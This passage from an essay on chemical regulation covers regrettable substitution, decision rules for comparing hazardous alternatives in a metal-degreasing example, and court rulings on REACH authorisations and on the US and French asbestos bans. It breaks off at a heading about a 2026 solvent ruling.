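Bisphenols are one of several cases. The National Research Council recounts that in the 1990s, some makers of car-brake cleaner replaced methylene chloride with n-hexane. The new cleaner worked well, but some mechanics who used it developed nerve damage.

*Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods* attributes most such cases to slow and inadequate assessment of the replacements. It adds that companies need to register a new substance only if they make more than one tonne of it a year. If several replacements share the market, each in small quantities, they can all go on sale with little testing.

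Regulation itself can contribute to regrettable substitution. In *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, Dosunmu and colleagues examine European chemicals law and the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. They found that companies often choose substitutes using poor data and under pressure to comply quickly, while different regulators work under separate rules. The US Government Accountability Office likewise warns that quickly removing a hazardous chemical can lead to substitutes whose risks are largely unknown.

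The way researchers compile lists of bad substitutes can also hide gaps in the data. *An Overview of Potential Alternatives for the Multiple Uses of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2025) sorted possible replacements for PFAS by looking them up in a database of official and unofficial lists of hazardous chemicals. A replacement counted as regrettable if it was on one of five lists of substances that were banned, restricted or likely to be, such as the Stockholm Convention's, and as potentially regrettable if it was only on other lists. Anything not in the database was labeled a substitute "without presently identified concerns". That label is accurate, but it covers both chemicals that have passed many tests and chemicals that nobody has studied.

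### Two opposite biases

Suppose that the chemical in use does harm h. A substitute has known harm k, and would do further harm d if an untested hazard turned out to be real, which has probability p. Switching reduces the expected harm only if

k + p × d < h, or equivalently p < (h − k) / d.

An assessor who assumes that an alternative's untested hazard is absent gives it a probability of 0, and will switch whenever the alternative's known harms are smaller than the harms of the chemical in use. Known harms include only those that somebody has looked for, so they tend to be smallest for the least-studied chemicals, which biases the comparison towards new chemicals. If the assessor instead assumes that the hazard is real, its probability is 1. Few new chemicals will then pass, and the comparison is biased towards those already in use.

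Suppose, for illustration, that h is 6, k is 2 and d is 8. The first assessor gives the substitute a score of 2 and switches, while the second gives it 10 and keeps the original chemical. Minimizing expected harm means switching if p is below one half. Neither assessor estimates p, although there is often some evidence about it. BPS had almost the same structure as a chemical known to affect hormones, so p was high for hormonal effects well before anyone had finished testing.

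### The proposed remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to assess whole classes of chemicals together, so that close relatives of a suspect chemical are also treated as suspect from the start. *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* recommends suspicion of obvious drop-in replacements for this reason. The EU partly adopted this approach in December 2024, when it restricted BPA in food packaging, along with other bisphenols that it had officially classified as having certain hazardous properties. Bisphenols that regulators have not yet classified can still fall outside the restriction.

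Members of a class can differ considerably, as BPS and BPF do in Rochester and Bolden's averages, so a ban on the class may remove a useful and fairly safe chemical. For this reason, *Unintentional role of regulation in regrettable substitution case of PFAS* supports assessing chemicals in groups but calls for "careful thought" about it. Group assessment also does not help when the substitute comes from another family, as n-hexane did.

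Worst-case defaults, such as EPA's "Moderate" rating for cancer, give manufacturers a reason to test their products, because a good result improves the score. They also keep old chemicals in use, for the reason the National Research Council's committee gave. EPA reduced this bias toward older chemicals by applying its default to BPA as well as to the replacements, but couldn't remove it, because a chemical that has been on the market for decades usually has fewer data gaps.

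The most direct remedy is to test substitutes before anyone switches to them. *Unintentional role of regulation* suggests that regulators should issue a registration number only after evaluating a substance. This would delay the switch. GAO says it can take years to understand fully whether a chemical is hazardous, and meanwhile people continue to breathe or swallow the old chemical.

Computer models that predict toxicity from a chemical's structure are much faster than testing. EPA used them to estimate harm to water life where it had no adequate measurements. One commenter called the estimates unreliable, and the agency replied that some compromises are unavoidable where data are scarce. A rough estimate of p is better than assuming that p is 0 or 1, so EPA has the stronger argument, provided that readers can see which numbers are predictions.

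Starting alternatives assessments earlier would reduce the delay. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* recommends encouraging them long before agencies restrict a chemical. Firms could then test substitutes without an approaching deadline. However, regulators would have to announce their suspicions early, and might sometimes alarm people about a chemical that turns out to be harmless.

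### The workshop's solvents

The metal workshop with greasy parts faces all these difficulties. In the late 1990s, scientists already knew or suspected that trichloroethylene, its existing solvent, caused cancer. They knew much less about n-propyl bromide, a possible replacement. An assessor who treated missing data as evidence of safety would have recommended switching, and many firms did. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* reports that cases of severe nerve damage among workers emerged within months. The US National Toxicology Program later classified n-propyl bromide as "anticipated to be a human carcinogen".

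The workshop's hazard table would now look something like this:

| Option | Known hazards | Still to check |
|---|---|---|
| A. Trichloroethylene, better ventilation | Cancer; harmful to breathe | How much vapour workers would still inhale |
| B. n-Propyl bromide | Severe nerve damage; probably cancer | Exposure compared with A |
| C. Water-based cleaning | Depends on the ingredients | Full list of ingredients; waste water; energy for heating and drying |
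| D. No degreasing | No cleaning chemical | Any new hazards from the changed process |

There is now little reason to choose option B. Option A is hard to assess with this method because better ventilation reduces exposure but leaves the hazard unchanged. Neither a tool such as GreenScreen nor the National Research Council's exposure comparison, which leaves out protective measures, would reflect that reduction. Leaving it out is reasonable when choosing a chemical, since fans can fail, but the workshop needs to count it if it may have to keep the solvent.

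Option C looks promising, but "water-based" describes only part of the recipe. If the supplier keeps one ingredient secret, an assessor using a strict worst-case default might reject the cleaner. The same default would rightly have rejected n-propyl bromide in the 1990s, but here it could leave workers using trichloroethylene because of missing information that the supplier could have provided in an afternoon. The workshop should ask for the full recipe before it scores any of the options.

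## Choosing the least harmful feasible option

After comparing harms, a decision-maker drops the options that are not feasible and applies a decision rule to the rest. These steps depend on two judgments that laboratory tests cannot settle, namely how much a safer option may cost and how to treat an option that is probably safe but might be very harmful.

### What counts as feasible

According to Winter, "technically feasible" in EU environmental law refers to the state of the art and excludes ideas that exist only in theory. "Economically feasible" requires estimating the alternative's cost, and an operator may reject an alternative that is excessively expensive compared with the original plan. Neither term has a numerical threshold. "Excessively expensive" could mean more than the firm can afford or more than the avoided harm is worth, and an option can pass one of these tests but fail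 the other.

The EU's main chemicals regulation, REACH (short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), combines feasibility with a decision rule. Its Annex XIV lists substances of very high concern, which companies may not sell or use after a set date unless the European Commission authorises the use. If a company shows that it adequately controls the risk, the Commission must say yes. Otherwise Article 60(4) applies, and the Commission may say yes only if both of these conditions hold:

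- the "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to human health or the environment";
- there are "no suitable alternative substances or technologies".

A very useful chemical therefore fails if something suitable could replace it. A chemical with no substitute also fails if its benefits are too small, even though it would pass a test that only compared alternatives.

When the Commission judges whether an alternative is suitable, Article 60(5) requires it to consider, among other things, whether switching would reduce the overall risk and whether the alternative is technically and economically feasible "for the applicant". That qualifier matters because a substitute that a large manufacturer could easily afford might bankrupt a small one.

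### The lead chromates case

Two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, are bright and durable, and manufacturers have used them in paint for bridges, warning signs and road markings. They can cause cancer and damage fertility. In 2013 a Dutch company, DCC Maastricht, applied to keep selling them for six uses. During the consultation, one participant's evidence suggested that alternatives were on sale for all six, at least under certain conditions. Two member states and Norway told the Commission that nobody in their countries used the pigments in yellow road paint, and one of the member states had banned that use 20 years earlier.

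The Commission nevertheless authorised the six uses in 2016, with 23 of the 28 member states in favour. It allowed customers to use the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough, and told them to send in evidence about alternatives by mid-2017, after the authorisation had begun.

Sweden sued, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision. The Commission appealed, but the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021) and confirmed that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available. If the applicant's evidence is insufficient, the Commission must refuse the application, and nobody else has to prove that a suitable alternative exists.

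The Commission objected that this standard was impossible to meet, since new information can overturn any scientific assessment. The judges replied that the applicant doesn't need absolute certainty. The Commission may grant an authorisation if it has examined enough reliable evidence and the remaining doubts are negligible. In this case, the Commission plainly still had doubts. Its condition that customers use the pigments only where necessary merely repeated the legal test, and it asked for evidence about alternatives that it should have had before granting the authorisation.

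The Commission's other argument was better. It admitted that alternatives were on the market but said they performed less well. It argued that nobody can judge whether a substitute is technically feasible without first deciding how much loss of performance to accept, and it had decided to accept none. The judges held that a rule against any loss of performance would be unlawful because it would block the replacements that REACH is meant to promote. They did not say how much loss is acceptable. So the Commission seems to have been right that someone must choose a threshold, but wrong that it could choose zero as a matter of principle.

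The environmental law group ClientEarth regretted that the 2019 judgment also left "economically and technically feasible" largely undefined, but it saw one consequence of the judgment as useful. *A Fresh Coat of Paint on the Analysis of Alternatives* (2019), by ClientEarth's lawyers and the campaign group ChemSec, explains that when applicants describe their uses broadly, doubt about one use can undermine the case for all the others.

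### Suitable for whom?

The General Court also distinguished whether a suitable alternative exists in general from whether the applicant can use it. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), officials had not previously considered the general question. An alternative is suitable in general if it is safer, technically and economically feasible in the EU, and available there, so one that works only in a laboratory does not qualify.

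If such an alternative exists but the applicant cannot use it, the Commission may still authorise the old chemical, provided that the benefits outweigh the risk and the applicant submits a substitution plan with a timetable for switching. A firm that can't afford the alternative is thus supposed to get extra time rather than a permanent exemption. (Campaigners dislike even this. EEB and ChemSec's *Alternatives Assessment and Substitution Planning under REACH* objects to treating a plan as a justification for continued use.)

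In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of another authorisation, this one for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in chrome plating. The University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2023.94* (2023) summarises the judgment. The judges again accepted that every scientific assessment involves uncertainty, but found the information on both risks and alternatives inadequate.

Since then, applicants have had to justify each property they want from a chemical and the level of performance they need. An applicant that says customers won't accept a slightly worse finish must show that it tried to persuade them. The European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025) reports that 12 pending applications fell short, mostly on these points. Some earlier analyses had rejected a substitute because it did not match every property of the original.

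### The case for making the applicant prove it

The applicant usually knows its product and customers better than any official does. If it benefits from doubt about alternatives, it has little reason to look for them. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) adds that the ruling helps companies already developing less dangerous products. Those companies lose sales when regulators let a competitor keep using the old chemical because nobody has finished checking the new one.

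Putting the burden of proof on the applicant protects people from a known hazard but can expose them to an unknown one. This can happen when the doubt is about whether an alternative is safer, as it was with n-propyl bromide in the 1990s, rather than whether it performs well enough, as in the lead chromates dispute. Had REACH existed then, a workshop applying to keep using trichloroethylene would have had to show that n-propyl bromide was unsuitable before anyone had gathered much evidence against it. A refusal would not have forced the workshop to switch to n-propyl bromide, but it would have made the switch more likely.

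Delay also weakens the rule. A company that applied on time may keep selling or using its chemical until the Commission decides. The General Court annulled the lead chromates authorisation believing that this would take the pigments off the market. On appeal, the Court of Justice of the European Union pointed out that the annulment instead let DCC Maastricht keep selling them without the authorisation's limits, which included annual caps of 2,100 tonnes on the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes on the red. It therefore kept the annulled decision in force until the Commission made a new one.

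The judges kept the annulled authorisation for chromium trioxide in force for only a year, which ended in April 2024 without a new decision. In 2025, the European Commission confirmed that companies covered by the annulled authorisation could keep using the chemical and no longer had to meet the authorisation's conditions.

The wording that led to these cases is likely to stay in force. In April 2026 the Commission dropped its planned revision of REACH, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

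### Scores for the workshop

The metal workshop with greasy parts can show how decision rules work. Suppose an assessor has scored each option's yearly harm from 0 (none) to 10 (very severe), first for the best guess and then for the worst case consistent with the evidence. All the scores and costs are invented.

| Option | Harm, best guess | Harm, worst case | Extra yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
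| A. Trichloroethylene, better ventilation | 8 | 8 | $0 |
| B. n-Propyl bromide | 3 | 9 | $10,000 |
| C. Water-based cleaning | 2 | 4 | $40,000 |
| D. No degreasing | 0 | 1 | $150,000 |

The scores for B are ones that an assessor might have given it in the 1990s.

The simplest rule is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The assessor needs only to rank the options on each criterion, without judging how big the differences are or which criterion matters most. On harm alone, D dominates the other three options and C dominates both A and B. When cost is included, no option dominates another, because every reduction in best-guess harm costs more money. Dominance is the least controversial rule, but it often leaves several options to choose from.

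### Ranking by priority

Another rule is to rank the criteria by importance, choose the option that does best on the most important one, and use the next only to break ties. The assessor still needs no measurements, only a ranking of the options on each criterion and an order of priority. If harm comes first, the workshop chooses D. It would do so even if D cost ten million dollars or C were only slightly more harmful than D. Few people would accept that without some limit on cost, so the least-harmful rule needs a feasibility test.

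Winter would not let officials weigh possible damage against economic benefits if the damage would be serious and irreparable, but would let them do so if it could be repaired. For damage that is uncertain but irreparable, such as genetically modified plants spreading their genes to wild relatives, Winter would forbid even a minimal risk unless the activity brings a benefit, like reduced pesticide use.

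### Weighted scoring

Weighted scoring allows a large gain on one count to make up for a small loss on another. The assessor gives each count a weight and adds up the results. If v is what it is worth, in dollars, to avoid one point of harm, then the workshop should

choose a so that v × H(a) + cost(a) is as small as possible.

This requires much more information than a ranking. The scores must measure harm, so that going from 8 to 3 really is five times as good as going from 3 to 2, and someone has to supply v. The choice depends heavily on v, and on which column of harm scores the assessor uses:

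| Value of avoiding one point of harm | Choice on best guesses | Choice on worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | A | A |
| $2,000 to $10,000 | B | A |
| $10,000 to $30,000 | B | C |
| $30,000 to about $36,700 | C | C |
| About $36,700 to $55,000 | C | D |
| Over $55,000 | D | D |

If the best guesses are right, B is the better option over a wide range of values, but it is never better in the worst case, because A is then both cheaper and less harmful.

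Putting a dollar value on harm makes this a form of cost-benefit analysis. Ashford instead proposes an open analysis of trade-offs, based on equity and justice. Winter (2006), in *Risks, Costs and Alternatives in EC Environmental Legislation*, also sees that environmental and economic interests have no common unit, and asks how anyone could weigh a destroyed habitat against lost jobs. Winter suggests a rougher method. Officials would draw up a table with a row for each measure and a column for each interest, such as economic freedom, consumers' needs and the environment, and fill it with plus signs, minus signs and zeros, using several signs for a strong effect. This avoids false precision, but an official still has to decide whether two pluses for the environment outweigh one minus for consumers.

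### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst case is least bad, regardless of their best guess about what will happen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule requires ranking the possible outcomes from best to worst, but no probabilities. That makes it attractive when nobody knows how likely a hazard is, and several philosophers have proposed it as a formal version of the precautionary principle.

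Maximin can be far too cautious. In the encyclopedia's example, one option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is 99% likely to be worth 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits maximin to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the options it rejects could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. The second condition makes little sense unless the guaranteed minimum is tolerable.

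Suppose the workshop can spend only $20,000 a year, so it must choose between A and B. Under maximin, it would keep trichloroethylene, because a harm of 8 is less than B's worst case of 9. It would forgo a probable five-point reduction in harm to avoid a possible one-point increase. If p is the probability of B's worst case, B's expected harm is 3 + 6p, which is less than 8 when p is less than five sixths. Gardiner's conditions don't hold here, since a guaranteed harm of 8 is hardly tolerable and the workers would care a great deal about reducing it.

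A rival rule, minimax regret, compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. It selects B, because keeping A could turn out five points worse if B proves safe, while switching to B could turn out only one point worse. To calculate regret, the assessor needs harm scores that measure the size of each difference. Some economists prefer this rule because it counts missed benefits, while the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Neither rule gives the workshop a comfortable answer, because the $20,000 limit removed both good options before either rule applied.

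### What the cost cap decides

Which option is chosen under the least-harmful rule depends on the cost cap. If the workshop treats anything up to $50,000 a year as affordable, A, B and C are feasible and it chooses C. With a cap of $200,000, D is also feasible and the workshop chooses D, although nothing about the chemicals has changed. In either case, an assessor could truthfully report that the workshop chose "the least harmful feasible option", and a reader who saw only that phrase would not know that the lower cap had ruled out an option with almost no harm.

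With either cap, best guesses and worst cases lead to the same choice, but only by luck. If C cost $60,000 instead of $40,000, a cap of $50,000 would leave only A and B, and the choice between them would again depend on how the assessor treats uncertainty. The owner supplies the cost estimates and may have an interest in making C look expensive. Winter would make the operator prove its costs, because officials usually can't see them, but an official would still need some way to check.

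The workshop could also reverse the rule by setting a limit on harm and buying the cheapest option within it. Suppose the limit is 4. On best guesses, B, C and D all qualify, and B is the cheapest. On worst cases, only C and D qualify, so the workshop chooses C. The assessor's choice of column therefore determines whether the workshop buys water-based cleaning or the regrettable substitute. An assessor could easily fill in only the best-guess column, and would then not notice that there was a decision to make.

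### The defence of stating it openly

A critic could say that alternatives assessment still relies on the value judgements its supporters disliked in risk assessment. O'Brien objected to officials deciding how much harm was acceptable, but setting a $50,000 cap also means accepting the harm that D would have prevented and C does not.

The critic is right that officials still have to make a judgement. Winter's defence is that they always made it, and that they do better to make it openly. In 2006 Winter observed that European product rules had traditionally referred only to health and the environment, while studies of how officials restricted chemicals showed that cost also played a role, "perhaps even a decisive one". Winter called this a contradiction between "declared environmentalism and clandestine economism", and wanted cost to be an official criterion so that people would have to reason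 about it.

Making cost an official criterion gives companies a reason to submit high estimates, and dollar figures may look more certain than a range of possible illnesses. Winter acknowledges the complaint that US cost-benefit rules, introduced under President Reagan, delayed environmental protection, but thinks careful rules can avoid these problems, partly by counting what industry earns from selling the substitutes.

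On balance Winter seems right, because people can challenge a judgement only if they know that somebody made it. In the lead chromates case, for example, the Commission told the judges that it had accepted no loss of performance at all, so they could explain why that threshold was unlawful. In the workshop, a published cap of $50,000 would let an employee point out that another $110,000 a year would remove most of the remaining harm, and ask the owner why that is too much.

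## Choosing the least burdensome restriction

A regulator chooses between restrictions on what the workshop's owner may do when cleaning metal. The law often requires the regulator to follow the least-burdensome rule, which means imposing the lightest restriction that reaches the chosen level of protection, L.

If somebody sues, the regulator may have to defend its restriction, r*, by showing that

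P(r*) ≥ L, and P(r) < L for every available r with B(r) < B(r*).

A ban nearly always passes the first half of the test, so lawsuits tend to be about the second half. How hard the second half is to satisfy depends on how high L is and how many lighter restrictions the regulator has to rule out.

### The test in three legal systems

In EU law the test is part of proportionality. The Court of Justice gave a standard version in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about a ban on giving hormones to farm animals. When several measures are suitable, authorities must choose the "least onerous", and even that one must not cause disadvantages out of proportion to its aims. So the lightest restriction that reaches L can still be unlawful if its burdens are too great. Some philosophers build the same condition into their versions of precaution.

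The companies in *Fedesa* argued that labelling meat and informing consumers would have been enough. They lost because the judges thought legislators had wide discretion in farm policy and a court should overrule them only if a measure was "manifestly inappropriate". The European test is therefore strict as worded, but courts often defer to legislators on whether a less burdensome measure would have worked.

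The European Commission applied proportionality to precaution in its *Communication on the precautionary principle* (2000). It wanted officials to consider less restrictive measures that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls, provisional limits or advice to people at risk. It wrote that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk", which rarely exists, though it accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. The Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk a political responsibility, so politicians set that level, though scientists can inform their decision.

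Article 5.6 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health sets a similar test for members. A country's measure breaks the rule only if another measure is reasonably available, would reach the country's chosen level of protection, and is "significantly less restrictive to trade". The complaining country must prove all three. Only the burden on trade counts, so a measure could ruin domestic firms and still pass.

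In a 1998 dispute over Australia's ban on uncooked Canadian salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the importing country alone chooses its level of protection but must state it clearly enough for the test to be applied. If it doesn't, WTO judges may infer the level from the measure already in force. This favors the country, because the level then equals whatever protection the existing measure gives, and a less burdensome measure qualifies as an alternative only if it protects just as well.

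The American version comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals. Under section 6, EPA could restrict a chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk". Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, quotes the limit that Congress added: the agency had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". Congress also listed the possible restrictions, from a total ban down to a warning label. It did not define "unreasonable risk", so nobody could read L from the Act. (The White House used a very similar phrase, "minimally burdensome", in its 2025 order on AI policy.)

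### The American asbestos ban

EPA treated asbestos as a test case for its powers under section 6. It began work in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 with future benefits discounted. The estimated cost was between $450 million and $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5.4 million per life saved.

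Asbestos companies and others sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out most of the ban. Judge Jerry Smith, who wrote the opinion, accepted that asbestos was dangerous and that EPA could regulate it across many industries at once. He objected mainly to how the agency had compared its options.

EPA had compared no further regulation under the Act with a world in which nobody made asbestos products. It had looked at five versions of the ban that differed only in their dates. It had also considered warning labels, stricter workplace rules and leaving the problem to other agencies, but rejected them all without calculating how many lives each would save or at what cost. EPA thought such calculations unnecessary because no level of exposure to asbestos is free of risk.

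Smith replied that Congress had not asked EPA to reduce risk to zero. The agency should have started with the lightest restriction, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a heavier one only if too much risk remained. It could not "simply skip several rungs" to a ban, which would be lawful only if every lighter restriction was inadequate. Otherwise EPA could ban almost anything, since banning nearly any product would prevent some harm.

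Smith also objected to the baseline because EPA had measured the ban's benefits without allowing for dust controls that employers could already install. Suppose, with invented figures, that asbestos would kill 100 people under current practice, 20 with better controls and none under a ban. The ban saves 100 lives compared with current practice but only 20 compared with better controls, and the second figure shows whether going beyond controls is worthwhile. For asbestos pipe, EPA did argue that contractors seldom obeyed workplace rules. If that was true, controls would have saved fewer lives than expected, but EPA needed to estimate how many fewer.

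### The dangers of the substitutes

EPA had refused to weigh the harm that asbestos substitutes might do, even those known to cause cancer. It argued that it should not have to measure the risks of every replacement before acting on a serious and well-understood hazard. Smith answered that "a death is a death", whichever material causes it, and that without a comparison EPA could not know whether the ban would make workplaces safer.

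Brakes were the most important example. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos in brakes and similar products would save more than 102 of the 148 discounted lives. But engineers whom EPA had commissioned reported that substitutes for replacement brakes might not be available soon and might not be safe. Older cars had brake systems designed for asbestos, and might stop less well with anything else. If so, extra road deaths could outnumber the deaths the ban prevented. New cars were different, because manufacturers were already building most of them with other brakes. Smith thought a ban for new cars looked reasonable, and might have upheld it if EPA had properly considered lighter restrictions.

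Smith was less fair about water pipes. The likely replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from the carcinogen vinyl chloride. In separate proceedings, EPA had estimated that PVC plants might cause as many as 20 deaths a year, and Smith compared this with the three or four lives that banning asbestos pipe would save over 13 years. But the estimate was for PVC plants in general. The relevant number was the deaths that the additional PVC pipe would cause, which could have been much smaller, and stricter controls might have cut the plants' total to one death a year. EPA was in a weak position to make this point because it had not estimated the additional deaths either.

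This part of the ruling resembles alternatives assessment more than its reputation suggests. O'Brien and Tickner also want decision-makers to examine what will replace a harmful product, because the replacement can cause harm too, as when mechanics developed nerve damage from n-hexane. Smith sensibly limited this duty by not requiring EPA to find and test every substitute. The agency had to compare the risks only once somebody produced credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous. The drawback is that companies selling the old product have a strong incentive to produce such evidence, and each new study gives the agency more work.

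### What a life cost

The best-known passage in the ruling concerns the price of the ban. For four products, Smith set out EPA's own estimates:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

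Smith wrote that an agency willing to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life had not carried out a meaningful economic review.

These figures explain less of the result than people tend to assume. The four products together accounted for only about seven of the lives the ban was expected to save. Brakes accounted for far more, at a much lower cost per life, but Smith rejected that part of the ban too, because of the substitutes and because lighter restrictions had not been examined.

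Cost per life bears on the earlier decision about how much risk to tolerate, not on the least-burdensome rule. Smith considered it under the word "unreasonable", which the court read as requiring EPA to balance the severity and likelihood of an injury against the harm regulation does to manufacturers and consumers. The judges were therefore reviewing both the level of protection and the means of reaching it.

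### The French asbestos ban

France banned asbestos from the start of 1997. The decree allowed temporary exceptions for chrysotile, the most widely used kind, where no substitute was both safer for workers and technically adequate, so deciding on an exception required comparing chrysotile with its alternatives.

Canada, a major exporter of chrysotile, complained to the WTO. (Canada and Quebec had also filed briefs against EPA's ban.) Canada argued that France could have relied on "controlled use", meaning working practices that keep people from breathing the fibres. Most chrysotile was by then bound in cement products, which Canada said posed little danger if people handled them properly. It also argued that France had not quantified the risk and did not know enough about the substitute fibres.

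The Appellate Body rejected these arguments in *EC–Asbestos* (2001). It applied the WTO's general trade rules, which allow a country to restrict trade where this is "necessary" to protect human life or health. It first recognized France's right to choose its level of protection, which France had defined as halting the spread of asbestos-related health risks. It then held that nobody could reasonably expect France to adopt an alternative that would continue "the very risk that the Decree seeks to 'halt'".

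Whether the risk would continue under controlled use was a question of evidence. The panel that first heard the case consulted four scientists and found that controlled use was still not proven to be effective, and that even careful practice could leave a significant risk of disease. Controls seemed especially doubtful for building workers and people doing repairs at home, who were among the main users of asbestos cement. Householders sawing through old cement panels work unsupervised, whereas a factory can fit extractor fans and check that they work.

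The judges did not require France to quantify the risk. They also thought it legitimate to ban a very risky product while allowing a less risky one, so France did not have to show that the substitutes were harmless.

### Why the results differed

Both governments made much the same argument. EPA had also said that lighter restrictions would leave an unacceptable risk, because no other agency could deal with asbestos at every stage from manufacture to disposal. It lost with this argument and France won with it. The legal tests differed in several ways that help to explain why:

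| | EPA's ban | France's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the level of protection | Congress, through the undefined phrase "unreasonable risk" | The French government |
| The level | More than zero risk, but never stated | A halt to asbestos-related risks |
| Lighter options to rule out | Every lighter restriction in the Act | Controlled use, which Canada had proposed |
| Role of cost | EPA had to weigh it against the lives saved | No limit on the cost per life |

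The level of protection, L, probably mattered most. If L is a complete halt to the risks from asbestos, every measure that leaves people exposed to it fails, however many such measures there are. EPA reasoned as if it had the same L when it pointed out that no exposure is safe. The Fifth Circuit held that Congress had ruled out that level, and EPA had no other. Without specifying how much risk was acceptable, EPA could not show that labels or dust controls left too much.

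Formally, the burden of proof fell on the side defending the ban in both cases. EPA had to support its ban with substantial evidence, and under the WTO's general rules France's side had to show that its ban was necessary. (Under Article 5.6 the burden would have been on Canada.) But EPA had to rule out every less burdensome option on Congress's list, for each group of products, while France's side had to answer only the alternative that Canada put forward. The Appellate Body made this explicit in a 2005 case about online gambling, holding that a government need not prove in advance that no alternative exists and has to respond only to those that the complaining country names.

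The weakness of the French approach is that a government that defines its level of protection as "no risk from this product" has already chosen a ban, so the search for a lighter restriction is a formality. German developers similarly rule out alternatives when they define a project's purpose as dredging a particular river. For asbestos this did little harm, because the panel found good evidence that controls would leave a serious risk. It would matter more if a government set an equally strict level for a minor hazard to shut out foreign competitors. WTO law offers some protection by forbidding arbitrary discrimination and disguised restrictions on trade, but neither prohibition depends on the least-burdensome test.

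The American approach fails in the opposite direction. If a regulator must calculate the costs and benefits of every lighter restriction for every product, the companies it regulates can always point to a restriction it has not studied. The least-burdensome rule causes this paralysis by analysis whenever a court demands full figures for each option. France avoided this partly because nobody required such figures.

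### Was EPA's analysis simply poor?

Many environmentalists concluded from the 1991 ruling that the Act was unworkable. They reasoned that if EPA's ten years of work and 45,000-page record were not enough to ban asbestos, that much evidence would never be enough to ban anything else. The legal scholar Rachel Rothschild disputes this in *Unreasonable Risk* (2023). She went through archival documents, many of which nobody outside EPA had seen, and concluded that the agency could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with information it already had.

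In Rothschild's account, two things went wrong. EPA clashed with the White House budget office over whether EPA or OSHA, the workplace safety agency, should deal with asbestos. EPA also refused to quantify much of the harm that the ban would prevent.

The ruling supports the second point. EPA counted only the lives that the ban would save before the year 2000 and described all later ones as "unquantified benefits". Because asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, this count left out much of the benefit. Smith noted that a 20-year-old starting work would still be in danger more than thirty years after EPA stopped counting. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could matter in close cases, but not that they could justify costs of tens of millions of dollars per life saved.

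The pipe ban would have had to save roughly 26 to 45 people to cost $5 million per life, but EPA had counted only three. Counting lives saved over a longer period might have closed some of that gap, though probably not all of it. The cost per life was already low for brakes, so no such increase was necessary.

EPA made other avoidable mistakes. It waited until the hearings had ended to announce that it would estimate some exposures from similar activities, so nobody could challenge the method in time. When the pipe industry showed that one of EPA's figures was too high, the agency replied that another was probably too low.

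Rothschild is persuasive about the cost figures, but they were only one of the court's complaints. The "least burdensome" wording also required estimates of the lives that labels and dust controls would save, and EPA would have lacked these even if its estimates for the ban had been perfect. Most plausibly, the wording set a demanding test and EPA made little attempt to meet it. The brake ban for new cars suggests that a better-prepared agency could have won on some products.

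### From 1991 to the 2016 amendment

According to Rothschild, EPA never reissued the asbestos rule, and it attempted no other ban of an existing chemical under section 6 while the 1976 wording was in force. State governments filled part of the gap, and by the 2010s they had passed more than 1,100 laws on harmful chemicals. Manufacturers disliked having to meet so many different requirements and began to favour a single federal system.

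That made a bargain possible in 2016, when Democrats in Congress agreed to limit the states' powers over chemicals and Republicans agreed to strengthen the Act. Congress removed the words "least burdensome". The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, quotes the new text in a case about the solvent methylene chloride. EPA must now decide whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk.

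EPA now considers costs only when it chooses between restrictions. It must consider the cost-effectiveness of its proposal and of at least one alternative rule. Before it bans a use, it must also consider, as far as practicable, whether a feasible and safer substitute will be available in time. The amended Act therefore separates two decisions that the Fifth Circuit had combined in 1991. EPA first sets L based on risk alone, then compares ways of reaching it.

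Rothschild thinks the Democrats struck a bad bargain. They prioritized keeping costs out of the decision about risk because they believed cost-benefit analysis had defeated the asbestos ban. In Rothschild's view, EPA's real problem was weak evidence of harm, and any method of deciding when to regulate needs that evidence.

EPA's rule on trichloroethylene, the metal workshop's solvent, shows what the new version allows. The rule bans industrial and commercial uses but gives firms time to change over, protects workers in the meantime, and temporarily exempts critical uses that have no feasible safer alternative (EPA, 2025). The workshop could not rely on such an exemption if water-based cleaning works well enough for its parts.

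### The solvent ruling of September 2026

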